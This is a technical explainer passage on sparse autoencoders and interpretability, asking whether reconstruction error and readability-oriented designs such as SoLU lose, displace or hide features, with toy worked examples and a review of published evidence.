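# Do sparse autoencoders hide the features they do not show? Interpretability and information loss in sparse feature decomposition

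## What is a sparse feature decomposition, and why does it leave something out?

A sparse feature decomposition describes a neural network's internal activity as a sum of a few parts, drawn from a very large set of possible parts. The activity itself consists of long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a person reading them. Researchers hope that a person can name each part by what it is active on, such as Arabic text or DNA sequences. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activity of the first. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. The few parts almost never add up exactly to the original list, and this report is about the difference.

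### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), which pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the activation and written x. Some activations are inside a block called the multilayer perceptron (MLP), where a nonlinear function acts on each number separately. Each of these numbers is called a neuron. Other activations are in the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special role.

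A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and can use, such as "this text is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. An activation is then a sum of directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes a weak form of this hypothesis, that some concepts are directions, from a strong form, that all of them are. The weak form has good support, but researchers have found models that violate the strong form.

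Many neurons seem to respond to more than one feature. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, cite a neuron in a vision model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and describe one in their own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are polysemantic, while a unit that responds to only one feature is monosemantic.

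Polysemantic neurons can arise simply because the features' directions don't line up with the neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features on perpendicular directions, rotated 45 degrees from the neurons' axes. Both neurons respond to both features, but rotating the axes to match the features separates them perfectly. In superposition, by contrast, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

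The smallest useful example has three features in two dimensions. Each feature is an arrow of length 1 drawn from the centre of a sheet of paper, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart. A feature's reading is how far the activation extends along its arrow, or zero if that value is negative.

| Features present | Activation | Raw readings | Readings with negatives removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
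| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the reading is exact. With two, it finds the right features but at half their strength. A search for the shortest list of features that fits the activation would recover the full strength. With all three, the arrows cancel, and the activation is the same as for an empty input. Shi and colleagues point out that no method of reading can tell those two cases apart.

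Overlap therefore causes little interference as long as features rarely occur together. If two unrelated features each appear on 1% of inputs, they appear together on about one input in ten thousand. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions, and varied how often the features occurred. When the features were common, the network represented the two most important ones in separate dimensions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

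Researchers now dispute how much of this applies to the neurons of large models. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field had misread its classic examples from vision models, and estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one recent language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron activates for two seemingly unrelated things, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but contributes the word "John" in both cases. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer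 MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. If that is right, the case for sparse autoencoders is weaker for neurons but still holds for the residual stream, where Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained theirs. In either place the autoencoder leaves a remainder, for reasons that do not depend on this dispute.

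### How a sparse autoencoder works

Under superposition, a decomposition has to recover a long list of feature values from a much shorter vector x. This is impossible in general, because many lists give the same vector, but it becomes possible when most of the values are zero, as in the table above. Exact methods for finding the sparsest list take a great deal of compute. Bricken and colleagues also worried that strong methods might recover features the model itself cannot access. A sparse autoencoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers, so it takes less compute and, in their view, is a fairer way to find the features the model can access.

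The first half of the autoencoder is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed vector b from the activation, multiplies the result by a matrix, and adds another fixed vector c. This gives one number for each of the autoencoder's units, which are its latents. A nonlinear function σ then sets most of these numbers to zero. What is left is the code, z:

z = σ(W₁(x − b) + c)

An autoencoder usually has far more latents than x has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues used up to 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4.

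The second half is the decoder. Each latent has its own fixed direction in activation space, stored as a column of a second matrix. The decoder multiplies each direction by the activity of its latent, adds the results together, and puts back the vector b. The outcome is the reconstruction, x̂:

x̂ = W₂z + b

A latent is part of the autoencoder. It is a candidate for a feature of the model, but nothing in the equations guarantees that it matches one.

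Training adjusts both matrices and both fixed vectors over a great many activations (8 billion in the case of Bricken and colleagues) so as to make a training loss as small as possible:

training loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, S(z), penalises codes that are not sparse, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Neither term rewards a latent for being understandable. Researchers hope that sparsity will make latents understandable, but Sharkey and colleagues warn that it is a poor proxy for this when optimised hard enough.

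Three designs are in common use, and they differ mainly in how they keep the code sparse:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative numbers to zero and charges for the sum of all the latents' activities.
- TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.
- JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, zeroes anything below it, leaves anything above it unchanged, and charges for the number of active latents.

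### Why fewer latents mean a larger error

Two measurements describe the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy. L0 is the average number of latents active at once. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the average squared error of the reconstruction, divided by the average squared error from always predicting the average activation. FVU is 0 when the reconstruction is perfect and 1 when the autoencoder does no better than that constant prediction.

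Suppose the average activation is zero, and one activation is built from three perpendicular directions of length 1, with strengths 5, 2 and 1. Its squared length is 25 + 4 + 1 = 30. A code with all three latents active reconstructs it exactly. With two active, the best code drops the weakest direction and has a squared error of 1, or 3.3% of the squared length. With only one active, the best code keeps the strongest direction and has a squared error of 4 + 1 = 5, or 16.7%.

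The same logic applies to real dictionaries, which have thousands of overlapping directions. Any reconstruction possible with two latents is also possible with three, because the third can be set to zero. So, for a given dictionary, the lowest achievable error either stays the same or grows as fewer latents are allowed to be active. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the JumpReLU design, describes sparsity and faithful reconstruction as "in tension" for this reason.

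The choice of penalty also affects the error. For the same three numbers, with an L1 penalty and λ = 2, the training loss is smallest when every strength drops by 1, so that 5, 2 and 1 become 4, 1 and 0. Two latents are active, but the squared error is 3, three times the minimum for a two-latent code. The penalty pulls every activity towards zero, including those that should be large, an effect that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues call shrinkage in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. JumpReLU with the same λ avoids shrinkage. Switching on the third latent would reduce the error by 1 but add 2 to the penalty, so it stays off and the other two keep their full strength. The improved designs remove some avoidable error, but not the error that comes from using only two latents.

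People accept some reconstruction error in exchange for a code short enough to go through item by item, with a label on each item. A perfect reconstruction is easy to get and of little use by itself. The model's own coordinates already "reconstruct" x with no error, and people could not read those coordinates.

One of the latents that Bricken and colleagues examined shows how good such a label can be. Text in Arabic script made up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active. When they switched the latent off, the model got worse at predicting Arabic script. They found only one neuron with any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and only one of those examples was Arabic. Anyone studying that model neuron by neuron would have missed the feature. Bricken and colleagues say they picked this latent because it was easy to analyse, so it is little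 evidence of how good a typical label is.

More sparsity does not always make a decomposition easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues found that letting more latents be active made latents harder to explain by simple patterns of tokens. Up to a point, though, it also made finding a single latent that tracked a known property, such as sentiment, easier.

### What remains

The reconstruction error, ε, is whatever the reconstruction misses. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, define it as the activation minus the reconstruction, and it follows at once that

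x = x̂ + ε

This is true by definition for any autoencoder, so the decomposition splits the activation into two parts without losing either. Anyone who has the model and the autoencoder can compute ε for any input. In real models, ε is large enough to matter. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest autoencoder, the model's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

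Researchers often use a linear probe to find out what either piece contains. A probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict some property from a vector. It computes a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates, sometimes plus a constant. Because the weighted sum is linear, its value on x is its value on x̂ plus its value on ε. In the example with strengths 5, 2 and 1, a property might depend only on the third direction. With a two-latent reconstruction, a probe along that direction gives 0 on x̂ and 1 on ε, so the code contains no information about a property that the activation fully contains.

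A low score from a linear probe is weak evidence that a feature is absent. For example, Shi and colleagues analyze two features that share a single dimension, where one raises the value and the other lowers it. The best linear readout captures only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. But a readout that treats positive and negative values separately recovers both features almost perfectly once they are rare.

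Labels can also leave out information that the code contains, and this loss is separate from ε. When the Arabic latent was strongly active, 98% of the tokens were in Arabic script, compared with only 25% when it was barely active. The label "Arabic script" therefore fits the strong activity well but leaves most of the weak activity unexplained, although the decoder uses both.

The information in ε and the information that the labels omit may be missing only from the description, while the model still holds it as plainly as before. Alternatively, the pressure towards readable parts may have pushed this information into forms that are harder to read.

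Methods differ in whether they change the model. A post hoc method decomposes a finished model. Training a sparse autoencoder changes only the autoencoder's weights, so x stays the same and a probe can still read from it whatever it could before. A trained-in method changes the architecture or the training to make the model itself more readable. Sharkey and colleagues list several, including discrete codes, sparse weights and activation functions such as SoLU. These methods change x itself, and the pressure towards readability affects how the model stores its features. Sharkey and colleagues add that many such attempts have reduced performance and still allowed superposition to "sneak through". Bricken and colleagues worked on this approach for a considerable time before they turned to autoencoders. They even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out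 superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

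## What is the difference between hiding a feature and losing it?

A claim that a feature is missing is incomplete unless it specifies which representation the feature is missing from and which reader cannot find it there. The representation can be the activation x, the code z, the reconstruction x̂ or the error ε. The reader can be a person who looks up the labels of the active latents, a linear probe that computes a weighted sum, or all the later layers of the network, which compute whatever their weights allow.

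The choice of reader can change the answer completely. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined a model completing sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, so that the model has to supply the recipient's name. At the activation in question, a sparse autoencoder's full reconstruction explained 99.7% of the variance. The latents that the researchers had identified as carrying information about the names explained less than a third. Almost nothing was missing from the code, but most of it was missing for a person who relied on those labels. (The labels were for one task, and a fuller set would have covered more.)

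### Loss, displacement and hiding

Three words will keep these cases apart:

- Loss means that the reader cannot recover the information from the representation in question.
- Displacement means that the information is missing from the code but intact in the reconstruction error.
- Hiding means that the model still holds and uses the information, but the reader finds it harder to read than it was, or would have been, without the method.

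A displaced feature is therefore missing from the code but still present in the activation. Hiding is harder to establish, because it requires comparing the model with another state of itself, or with a model that someone would have to train. The model must also use the information, which a successful probe does not establish. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) discusses amnesic probing, an earlier technique that removes the information a probe has found and measures whether the model's behaviour changes. Probe accuracy turned out to be a poor guide to how much the model's task depends on a property.

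### A feature in the remaining 1%

A simple example is a layer with two dimensions and two independent features. Feature A is present half the time and adds 3 along the first axis. Feature B is present a tenth of the time and adds 0.5 along the second. An autoencoder has a single latent, which copies the first coordinate. Its fixed vector adds 0.05 along the second axis, which is B's average contribution.

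| Features present | How often | Activation x | Code z | Reconstruction x̂ | Error ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0.05) | (0, −0.05) |
| A only | 45% | (3, 0) | 3 | (3, 0.05) | (0, −0.05) |
| B only | 5% | (0, 0.5) | 0 | (0, 0.05) | (0, 0.45) |
| A and B | 5% | (3, 0.5) | 3 | (3, 0.05) | (0, 0.45) |

A feature that adds s and is present a fraction p of the time has variance s²p(1 − p). For A this is 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, and for B it is 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0225. The latent therefore explains 2.25 of the total variance of 2.2725, or 99%, which most people would consider excellent for an autoencoder.

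But the code is the same whether or not B is present, so it contains no information about B. All of that information is displaced into the error, whose second coordinate is 0.45 when B is present and −0.05 when B is absent.

The omission looks much larger when measured in bits. Knowing whether A is present provides 1 bit of information, since A is present half the time, while knowing whether B is present provides about 0.47 bits, since B is usually absent. The code therefore leaves out 32% of the information but only 1% of the variance. Variance depends on how far a feature moves the activation, which may have little to do with how informative the feature is or how much the model relies on it. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the general point that squared error does not directly measure whether a target remains predictable from the reconstruction. In this example, a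 latent for A reduces the squared error a hundred times as much as a latent for B would, so an autoencoder with room for only one will learn A.

In tests where the true features are known, larger autoencoders also tend to recover the frequent ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained four designs on synthetic data in which some features were much more common than others. The best design, TopK, recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Synthetic data may differ from a language model's activations, but the result shows that a code can reconstruct well and still lack many rare features.

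### What a post hoc method cannot do

The example is tidy, but the reason B survives in ε is general. Recall that a linear probe's value on x is its value on x̂ plus its value on ε or, with w for the probe's weights,

w·x = w·x̂ + w·ε

This holds for every probe and every autoencoder, including a very bad one.

A linear probe given both x̂ and ε can do at least as well as one given x. It can compute u·x̂ + v·ε with separate weights u and v, and setting both equal to w recovers the original probe, w·x. Other choices of weights may do better. A nonlinear probe can also recover x by adding the two parts first, though its output may not split into a separate contribution from each. For one-dimensional activations, for example, the square of x̂ + ε includes the cross term 2x̂ε, which depends on both parts.

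The later layers of the network also lose no information when they receive the reconstruction plus the error. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) inserted an autoencoder after each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and passed on both. The reconstructions left between 6% and 53% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer, but the model's outputs were identical to the original ones. They had to be, because the later layers received exactly the same numbers as they would have without the autoencoders.

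If someone discards the error ε, displaced information is lost to anything that then receives only the reconstruction x̂. This is why GPT-4 got worse when Gao and colleagues ran it on reconstructions. Probes can suffer too. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested probes that detect harmful intent in users' prompts. On prompts unlike the training data, linear probes trained only on reconstructions did significantly worse than probes on the residual stream. The post suggests that the autoencoders were "discarding" relevant information. That is true of the reconstruction, but the model still had the information, because any weighted sum w·x that worked better differed from w·x̂ only by w·ε.

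A post hoc method cannot hide a feature from anyone who keeps the reconstruction error, and it cannot make the model itself harder to read. It can only mislead a reader who takes the code for the whole activation. That is a real danger, because people who use sparse autoencoders usually look only at the code. The code can also mislead about what it does contain. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studies one such effect, in which a general latent fails to activate on cases that a more specific latent has taken over.

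Trained-in methods replace the original activation x with an activation x′ from a different model, and x′ need not contain what x contained, or contain it in the same form. There is no leftover vector in which to look for the difference. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) raises this concern about its own readable architecture, SoLU. The same concern applies when a developer takes a post hoc autoencoder and then trains the model to produce more agreeable latents, because that training changes the model's weights and the method is no longer post hoc.

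### Why the amount of information is the wrong measure

To compare x with x′, one needs a way of measuring information. The standard choice is mutual information. Written I(Y; R), it is the average number of bits by which knowing a representation R reduces uncertainty about a property Y. The data processing inequality states that applying a function c to the representation cannot increase it:

I(Y; R) ≥ I(Y; c(R))

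Anyone who has R can compute c(R), so having c(R) instead cannot be an advantage. An autoencoder computes the code from the activation and the reconstruction from the code, which gives

I(Y; x) ≥ I(Y; z) ≥ I(Y; x̂)

If Y indicates whether B is present in the example, the three values are 0.47, 0 and 0 bits, which is a sensible description of displacement.

Mutual information is close to useless for studying hiding. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) applies the inequality to BERT, an early language model. If no two sentences give BERT the same activations, which is a mild assumption when activations can take so many values, then one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does.

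The same argument would apply to a model trained to be readable and to one whose activations were scrambled and unreadable, as long as different sentences still gave different activations. By this standard, neither model has lost any information or is harder to read than the other. Pimentel and colleagues thought their result highlighted the need for a formal definition of "ease of extraction".

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to what a given reader can compute. Its example is an intercepted message in cipher. The message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but actual readers learn almost nothing from it.

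Let V be the set of prediction rules that a given reader may use. Each rule f takes in a representation and gives a probability to every possible value of Y. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the average surprise of the best available rule:

Hᵥ(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log f[R](Y), over all rules f in V

Here f[R](Y) is the probability that the rule gave to the value that turned out to be true. Usable information is the amount by which this uncertainty falls when the reader gets to see R:

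Iᵥ(R → Y) = Hᵥ(Y | nothing) − Hᵥ(Y | R)

When V contains every possible rule, usable information is ordinary mutual information. When V contains only linear predictions with a fixed spread of uncertainty, usable information is the amount of Y's variance that the best linear prediction explains. An ordinary linear regression probe therefore already measures usable information for a linear reader.

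Usable information does not obey the data processing inequality. Decrypting a message, for example, greatly increases what a human reader can get from it. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with the inequality because the computation creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. Computation can also make information less usable, which is the case that matters for hiding. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding of a property can have high total information but low linearly usable information. In the extreme case, the reader cannot tell that there is anything to find. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a strong pseudorandom generator, whose output looks like pure noise to any realistic observer without the key.

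Many researchers prefer simple probes because a complex probe may learn the task by itself. Pimentel and colleagues reply that one should always use the best-performing probe, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of the mutual information between the representation and the feature. That is good advice for testing whether a feature is lost, but not whether it is hidden, because a powerful enough probe will undo the hiding and score just as well as before. The evidence for hiding is that the gap between what a simple probe and a powerful one can recover is wider with the method than without it.

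### The same feature, harder to read

If B instead adds its 0.5 along the first axis, the same axis as A, the activation is 0 when neither feature is present, 0.5 with B alone, 3 with A alone and 3.5 with both. If the latent copies this number exactly, the reconstruction error is always zero.

The four values are all different, so the activation and the code each contain the full 0.47 bits about B. But the best linear prediction of B now explains only 1% of its variance, compared with 100% when B had its own axis. B moves the reading by 0.5 while A moves it by 3, and a linear function of a single number cannot separate the two effects. A linear classifier does somewhat better, because a threshold at 3.25 identifies the half of B's appearances that coincide with A.

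A reader with slightly more freedom has no trouble at all. The rule "B is present at 0.5 and 3.5" is always right. The network's own MLP layers could apply it with three neurons, where relu(t) means t if t is positive and 0 otherwise:

2·relu(x) − 2.4·relu(x − 0.5) + 2.4·relu(x − 3)

This equals 1 at 0.5 and 3.5, and 0 at 0 and 3. So the rest of the network could still use B easily even if a linear probe found almost nothing.

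A person reading the labels would do no better than the probe. The latent is labelled "A", so a value of 3.5 looks like a fairly strong case of A. Many analyses would not even record how strongly the latent is active. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which uses latents to form hypotheses about collections of text, leaves out this strength by default because it is not yet well understood.

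If the model always stored B on A's axis, the autoencoder has not hidden B. The linear probe gets the same 1% from x as from the code, so B was already hard to read before the autoencoder copied it. The autoencoder could even make B easier to read. If the latent has a threshold of 1, as in the JumpReLU design, it stays off when B appears alone, and the activation goes into the error instead. A linear reader with both x̂ and ε can then explain about half of B's variance, because the error is nonzero only when B is present without A.

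But suppose that B had its own axis in an ordinary model, and that a change meant to make the model more readable moved B onto A's axis, where later layers still used it. This change would hide B in the full sense, because the total information and the model's behavior would stay the same while the share of B that a linear probe can explain fell from 100% to 1%. The final activations are identical in both cases, so only a comparison with the ordinary model can tell the cases apart.

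A reader who examines one latent at a time can also miss a feature that the code as a whole contains. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves this for a simplified linear autoencoder. In the earlier version where B has its own axis, suppose the autoencoder has two latents, one along each axis, and we rotate both latents' directions by 45 degrees. If A and B are 1 when present and 0 when absent, the latents become (3A + 0.5B)/√2 and (3A − 0.5B)/√2. The reconstruction does not change, and a probe on both latents recovers B perfectly from their difference, but a linear probe on either latent alone explains 1% of B's variance.

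The proof does not imply that real autoencoders rotate their latents in this way, and a sparsity penalty discourages it because both rotated latents are active when only A is present. Yet too much sparsity can also cause mixing. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained an autoencoder on a toy model with known features, allowing fewer active latents than there were typically active features. The autoencoder learned latents that mixed features, and it reconstructed the activations better than an autoencoder built from the true features. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that each latent can safely be interpreted on its own.

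### What each account predicts

When a readable description of a model omits a feature, the feature may be lost, displaced or hidden. If it is lost from the model, even flexible probes can't find it in the activation, and the model no longer behaves in ways that depend on it. If it is displaced, a linear probe can still read it from the activation as well as before, and also from the error, but not from the reconstruction, and the model's behaviour is unchanged. If it is hidden, the model's behaviour still depends on it and a flexible probe can still find it, but a linear probe does worse than it does on a comparable model trained without the method.

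## Do models trained to be readable hide features?

The suspicion that a readable design can hide features goes back to a 2022 experiment at the AI company Anthropic. Elhage and colleagues replaced a single function inside their language models with a new one, the softmax linear unit (SoLU). They called SoLU a "double-edged sword for interpretability" because more of the models' neurons then made sense to human readers, but there were also signs that other features had moved to places where those readers would not look.

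### Making neurons compete

Many transformers pass the input of each MLP neuron through a function called GeLU. It multiplies the input x by roughly sigmoid(1.7x), a number close to 1 when x is large and positive and close to 0 when x is large and negative. Each neuron's output then depends only on its own input. SoLU uses softmax in place of sigmoid:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), with softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

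The softmax values are positive and add up to 1 across the layer, so a larger value for one neuron leaves less for the others. A single strongly active neuron gets nearly all of the total and keeps its value, while the others shrink towards zero. If a model spreads a feature over many neurons, the feature comes out much weaker than it went in. Elhage and colleagues hoped that this would push the model to give features their own neurons.

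With this change alone, SoLU models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater for larger models. The researchers then added a LayerNorm directly after SoLU, a standard operation that subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. They expected it to help with the scale of the activations and with training. It restored almost all of the lost performance. From 1 layer up to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), the SoLU models now performed like ordinary models of between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size. They did somewhat better at arithmetic and somewhat worse at trivia questions, with no general trend.

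If superposition helps a model, suppressing it should hurt performance, and at first it did. The LayerNorm restored performance without removing the gain in readability. Elhage and colleagues came to believe that it restored performance partly by allowing superposition again.

### How a spread-out feature gets through

To illustrate the mechanism with four neurons, suppose one feature uses a single neuron, with input (4, 0, 0, 0), and another is spread over all four, with input (1, −1, 1, −1). This example uses a LayerNorm without the learned scaling that real ones usually include.

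| Stage | Feature on one neuron | Feature spread over four |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (4, 0, 0, 0), length 4 | (1, −1, 1, −1), length 2 |
| After SoLU | (3.79, 0, 0, 0), length 3.79 | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), length 0.63 |
| After LayerNorm | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58), length 2 | (1, −1, 1, −1), length 2 |

The first feature keeps 95% of its length through SoLU and the second keeps 31%. (The second feature's shorter starting length makes little difference, since an input of (2, −2, 2, −2), with length 4, keeps only 35%.) LayerNorm then gives both vectors a length of 2. In the second case it returns exactly the original input, so the next layer receives the spread-out feature at full strength. Elhage and colleagues tried to interpret the activations before the LayerNorm, where this feature looks like faint background.

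The formula shows why. LayerNorm gives the same result for a vector and for any positive multiple of it. The denominator of the softmax is the same for every neuron, so it cancels:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

The denominator changes the numbers that researchers look at but not what the model does. Spread-out features therefore look faint partly because of where people measure them.

The two features do compete when they appear in the same vector, however. The input is then (5, −1, 1, −1), and SoLU reduces every neuron except the first almost to zero. After LayerNorm, each coordinate is within 0.01 of its value when the first feature appears alone. The spread-out feature therefore passes through when it is alone but nearly vanishes when a strong feature with its own neuron is also present. This fits the hypothesis of Elhage and colleagues that SoLU creates two tiers of features, in which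 those aligned with neurons dominate wherever they appear and the rest have a large effect only when the aligned features are absent.

Given the same inputs, the third neuron of an ordinary GeLU layer would be at 0.84 whenever the spread-out feature was present, with or without the other feature, so a linear probe could always read the feature from that neuron. After SoLU, the same neuron is at 0.44 when the feature is alone and at 0.02 when both are present. A linear probe does worse, which is part of what hiding requires. But when both features are present, the later layers also receive very little of the spread-out feature from this layer, so that part of the damage is closer to loss than to hiding.

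The example also holds the inputs fixed, but a model trained with SoLU can change them. It might give the spread-out feature its own neuron, making the feature easier to read, as SoLU was designed to do. Arithmetic on four neurons can't show whether a trained model does this.

### How much more readable were the neurons?

To measure the benefit, Elhage and colleagues took 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five sizes. The raters were co-authors, but they didn't know which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they saw about 20 passages that strongly activated it and spent one or two minutes looking for a pattern. They marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

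In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of the ordinary neurons and about 60% of the SoLU neurons passed. At 64 layers, the figures were 33% and 42%. With 60 neurons in each group, that gap is about five neurons, which could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than one or two minutes to recognise, but they also say that SoLU may work less well in deep models.

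They ran one control for the LayerNorm, a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU. Its score fell about halfway between those of the other two models. So some of the gain in readability may have come from the extra LayerNorm, which they later suspected of letting unreadable features through. Smuggling doesn't explain why LayerNorm would help by itself, and the study offers no other explanation.

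Some of the benefit is surely real. In a one-layer model, the researchers found a neuron that was active on text in base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. Neurons in a model this small act directly on the output, so the researchers could check this interpretation against the neuron's weights. As expected, the neuron made random-looking mixed-case strings more likely and common English words less likely. The researchers also made quick progress on the first MLP layers of larger models, where they had previously made almost none. For example, they found three neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. They did not go back and search the ordinary models in the same way.

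The ratings are weaker evidence than they look. In a note added after publication, the researchers write that they have become more pessimistic about the measure because it covers only a neuron's strong activations. They had hoped that a neuron with clean strong activations would usually be clean throughout, but later experiments made them doubt this, particularly for designs that aim to make the strong activations clean.

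SoLU is such a design. Its score could rise because neurons stopped responding to unrelated features, or because those features moved into weak activations that the raters never saw. Either change would produce the same ratings. One rater, who was less willing to ignore weak activations, passed only about 20% of the ordinary neurons, while the other two passed about 40%. All three passed about 60% of the SoLU neurons. This could mean that the average understates SoLU's true benefit, or equally that SoLU had made the weak activations too faint to notice.

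### The evidence that SoLU hides features

Elhage and colleagues also looked at weaker activations, both before and after the LayerNorm. They had the strong impression that neurons which seemed to have a clear meaning responded to many more unrelated things after the LayerNorm, especially when the neurons were only slightly active. One of them checked this on a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among the weak activations, those after the LayerNorm were much more likely to be unrelated. The check was informal, and he knew which examples came from before the LayerNorm and which from after, but the team thought the effect was too striking to come from bias.

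This is reasonable evidence that the LayerNorm strengthens something the neuron labels leave out. To show that the model hides features, one also has to show that it uses what the labels leave out, and that this is harder to read than it would have been in an ordinary model.

The recovery in performance is the evidence that the model uses the faint features. If restoring them caused the recovery, the model presumably needs them. Elhage and colleagues call this evidence circumstantial, and they attribute only "at least part" of the recovery to superposition, since a LayerNorm can help training in other ways.

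The recovery does not happen in every architecture either. Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, put SoLU followed by LayerNorm into several small image classifiers. Accuracy dropped by nearly 50% in designs from the MobileNet family and by about 1% in one from ConvNeXt. They conclude that some architectures depend much more than others on interference between features. If a LayerNorm always let superposition back in without hurting accuracy, the MobileNet designs should have recovered too. The study did not measure whether either kind of network became more readable.

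Elhage and colleagues suspect that the leftover features are "arguably harder to study than in a regular model", but there is no evidence for this comparison. They never measured how easily a reader could find the same feature in both kinds of model, although every SoLU model had an ordinary twin of the same size and with the same training settings. They could have started by training a linear probe on each model in a pair to detect the same property. Without such a test, we can't rule out that the faint features were just as hard to read in the ordinary model, in which case SoLU made some features clearer and hid none.

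Neel Nanda, one of the co-authors, later proposed three checks for smuggling in a one-layer SoLU model:

- Measure how much LayerNorm's scaling varies from input to input, since a LayerNorm that rescues suppressed features has to amplify some vectors more than others.
- Look for neurons that are weak before the LayerNorm but have a large direct effect on the model's prediction.
- Look for tokens on which the layer as a whole has a large direct effect although no single neuron does.

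Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, tried all three at a hackathon. The scaling grew with length for ordinary sentences and for repetitions of the word "ice", but for strings of random words it fell once they were longer than about 25 tokens. Smuggling requires the scaling to vary, but variation with length is not evidence of smuggling.

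For the second check, they removed weak activations after the LayerNorm and found no group whose removal did unusual damage. For the third, they picked positions that mattered to the prediction but had no outstanding neuron, and found that LayerNorm did not amplify these more than random positions.

They found no compelling evidence of smuggling but considered the question unresolved. They warned that they wrote the report quickly and did not check the results carefully. They used few prompts, mostly from a chatbot, and there may be little to smuggle in a one-layer model. This is a weak negative result, but it comes from the only known attempt at Nanda's checks. Three years later, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the smuggling account in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of mechanistic interpretability, and cited only the original study.

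### Neurons can be ambiguous without hiding anything

Even a design with no loophole may produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. Bricken and colleagues found them in models where only one neuron could be active at a time, and attribute them to how language models learn. Training minimises cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next.

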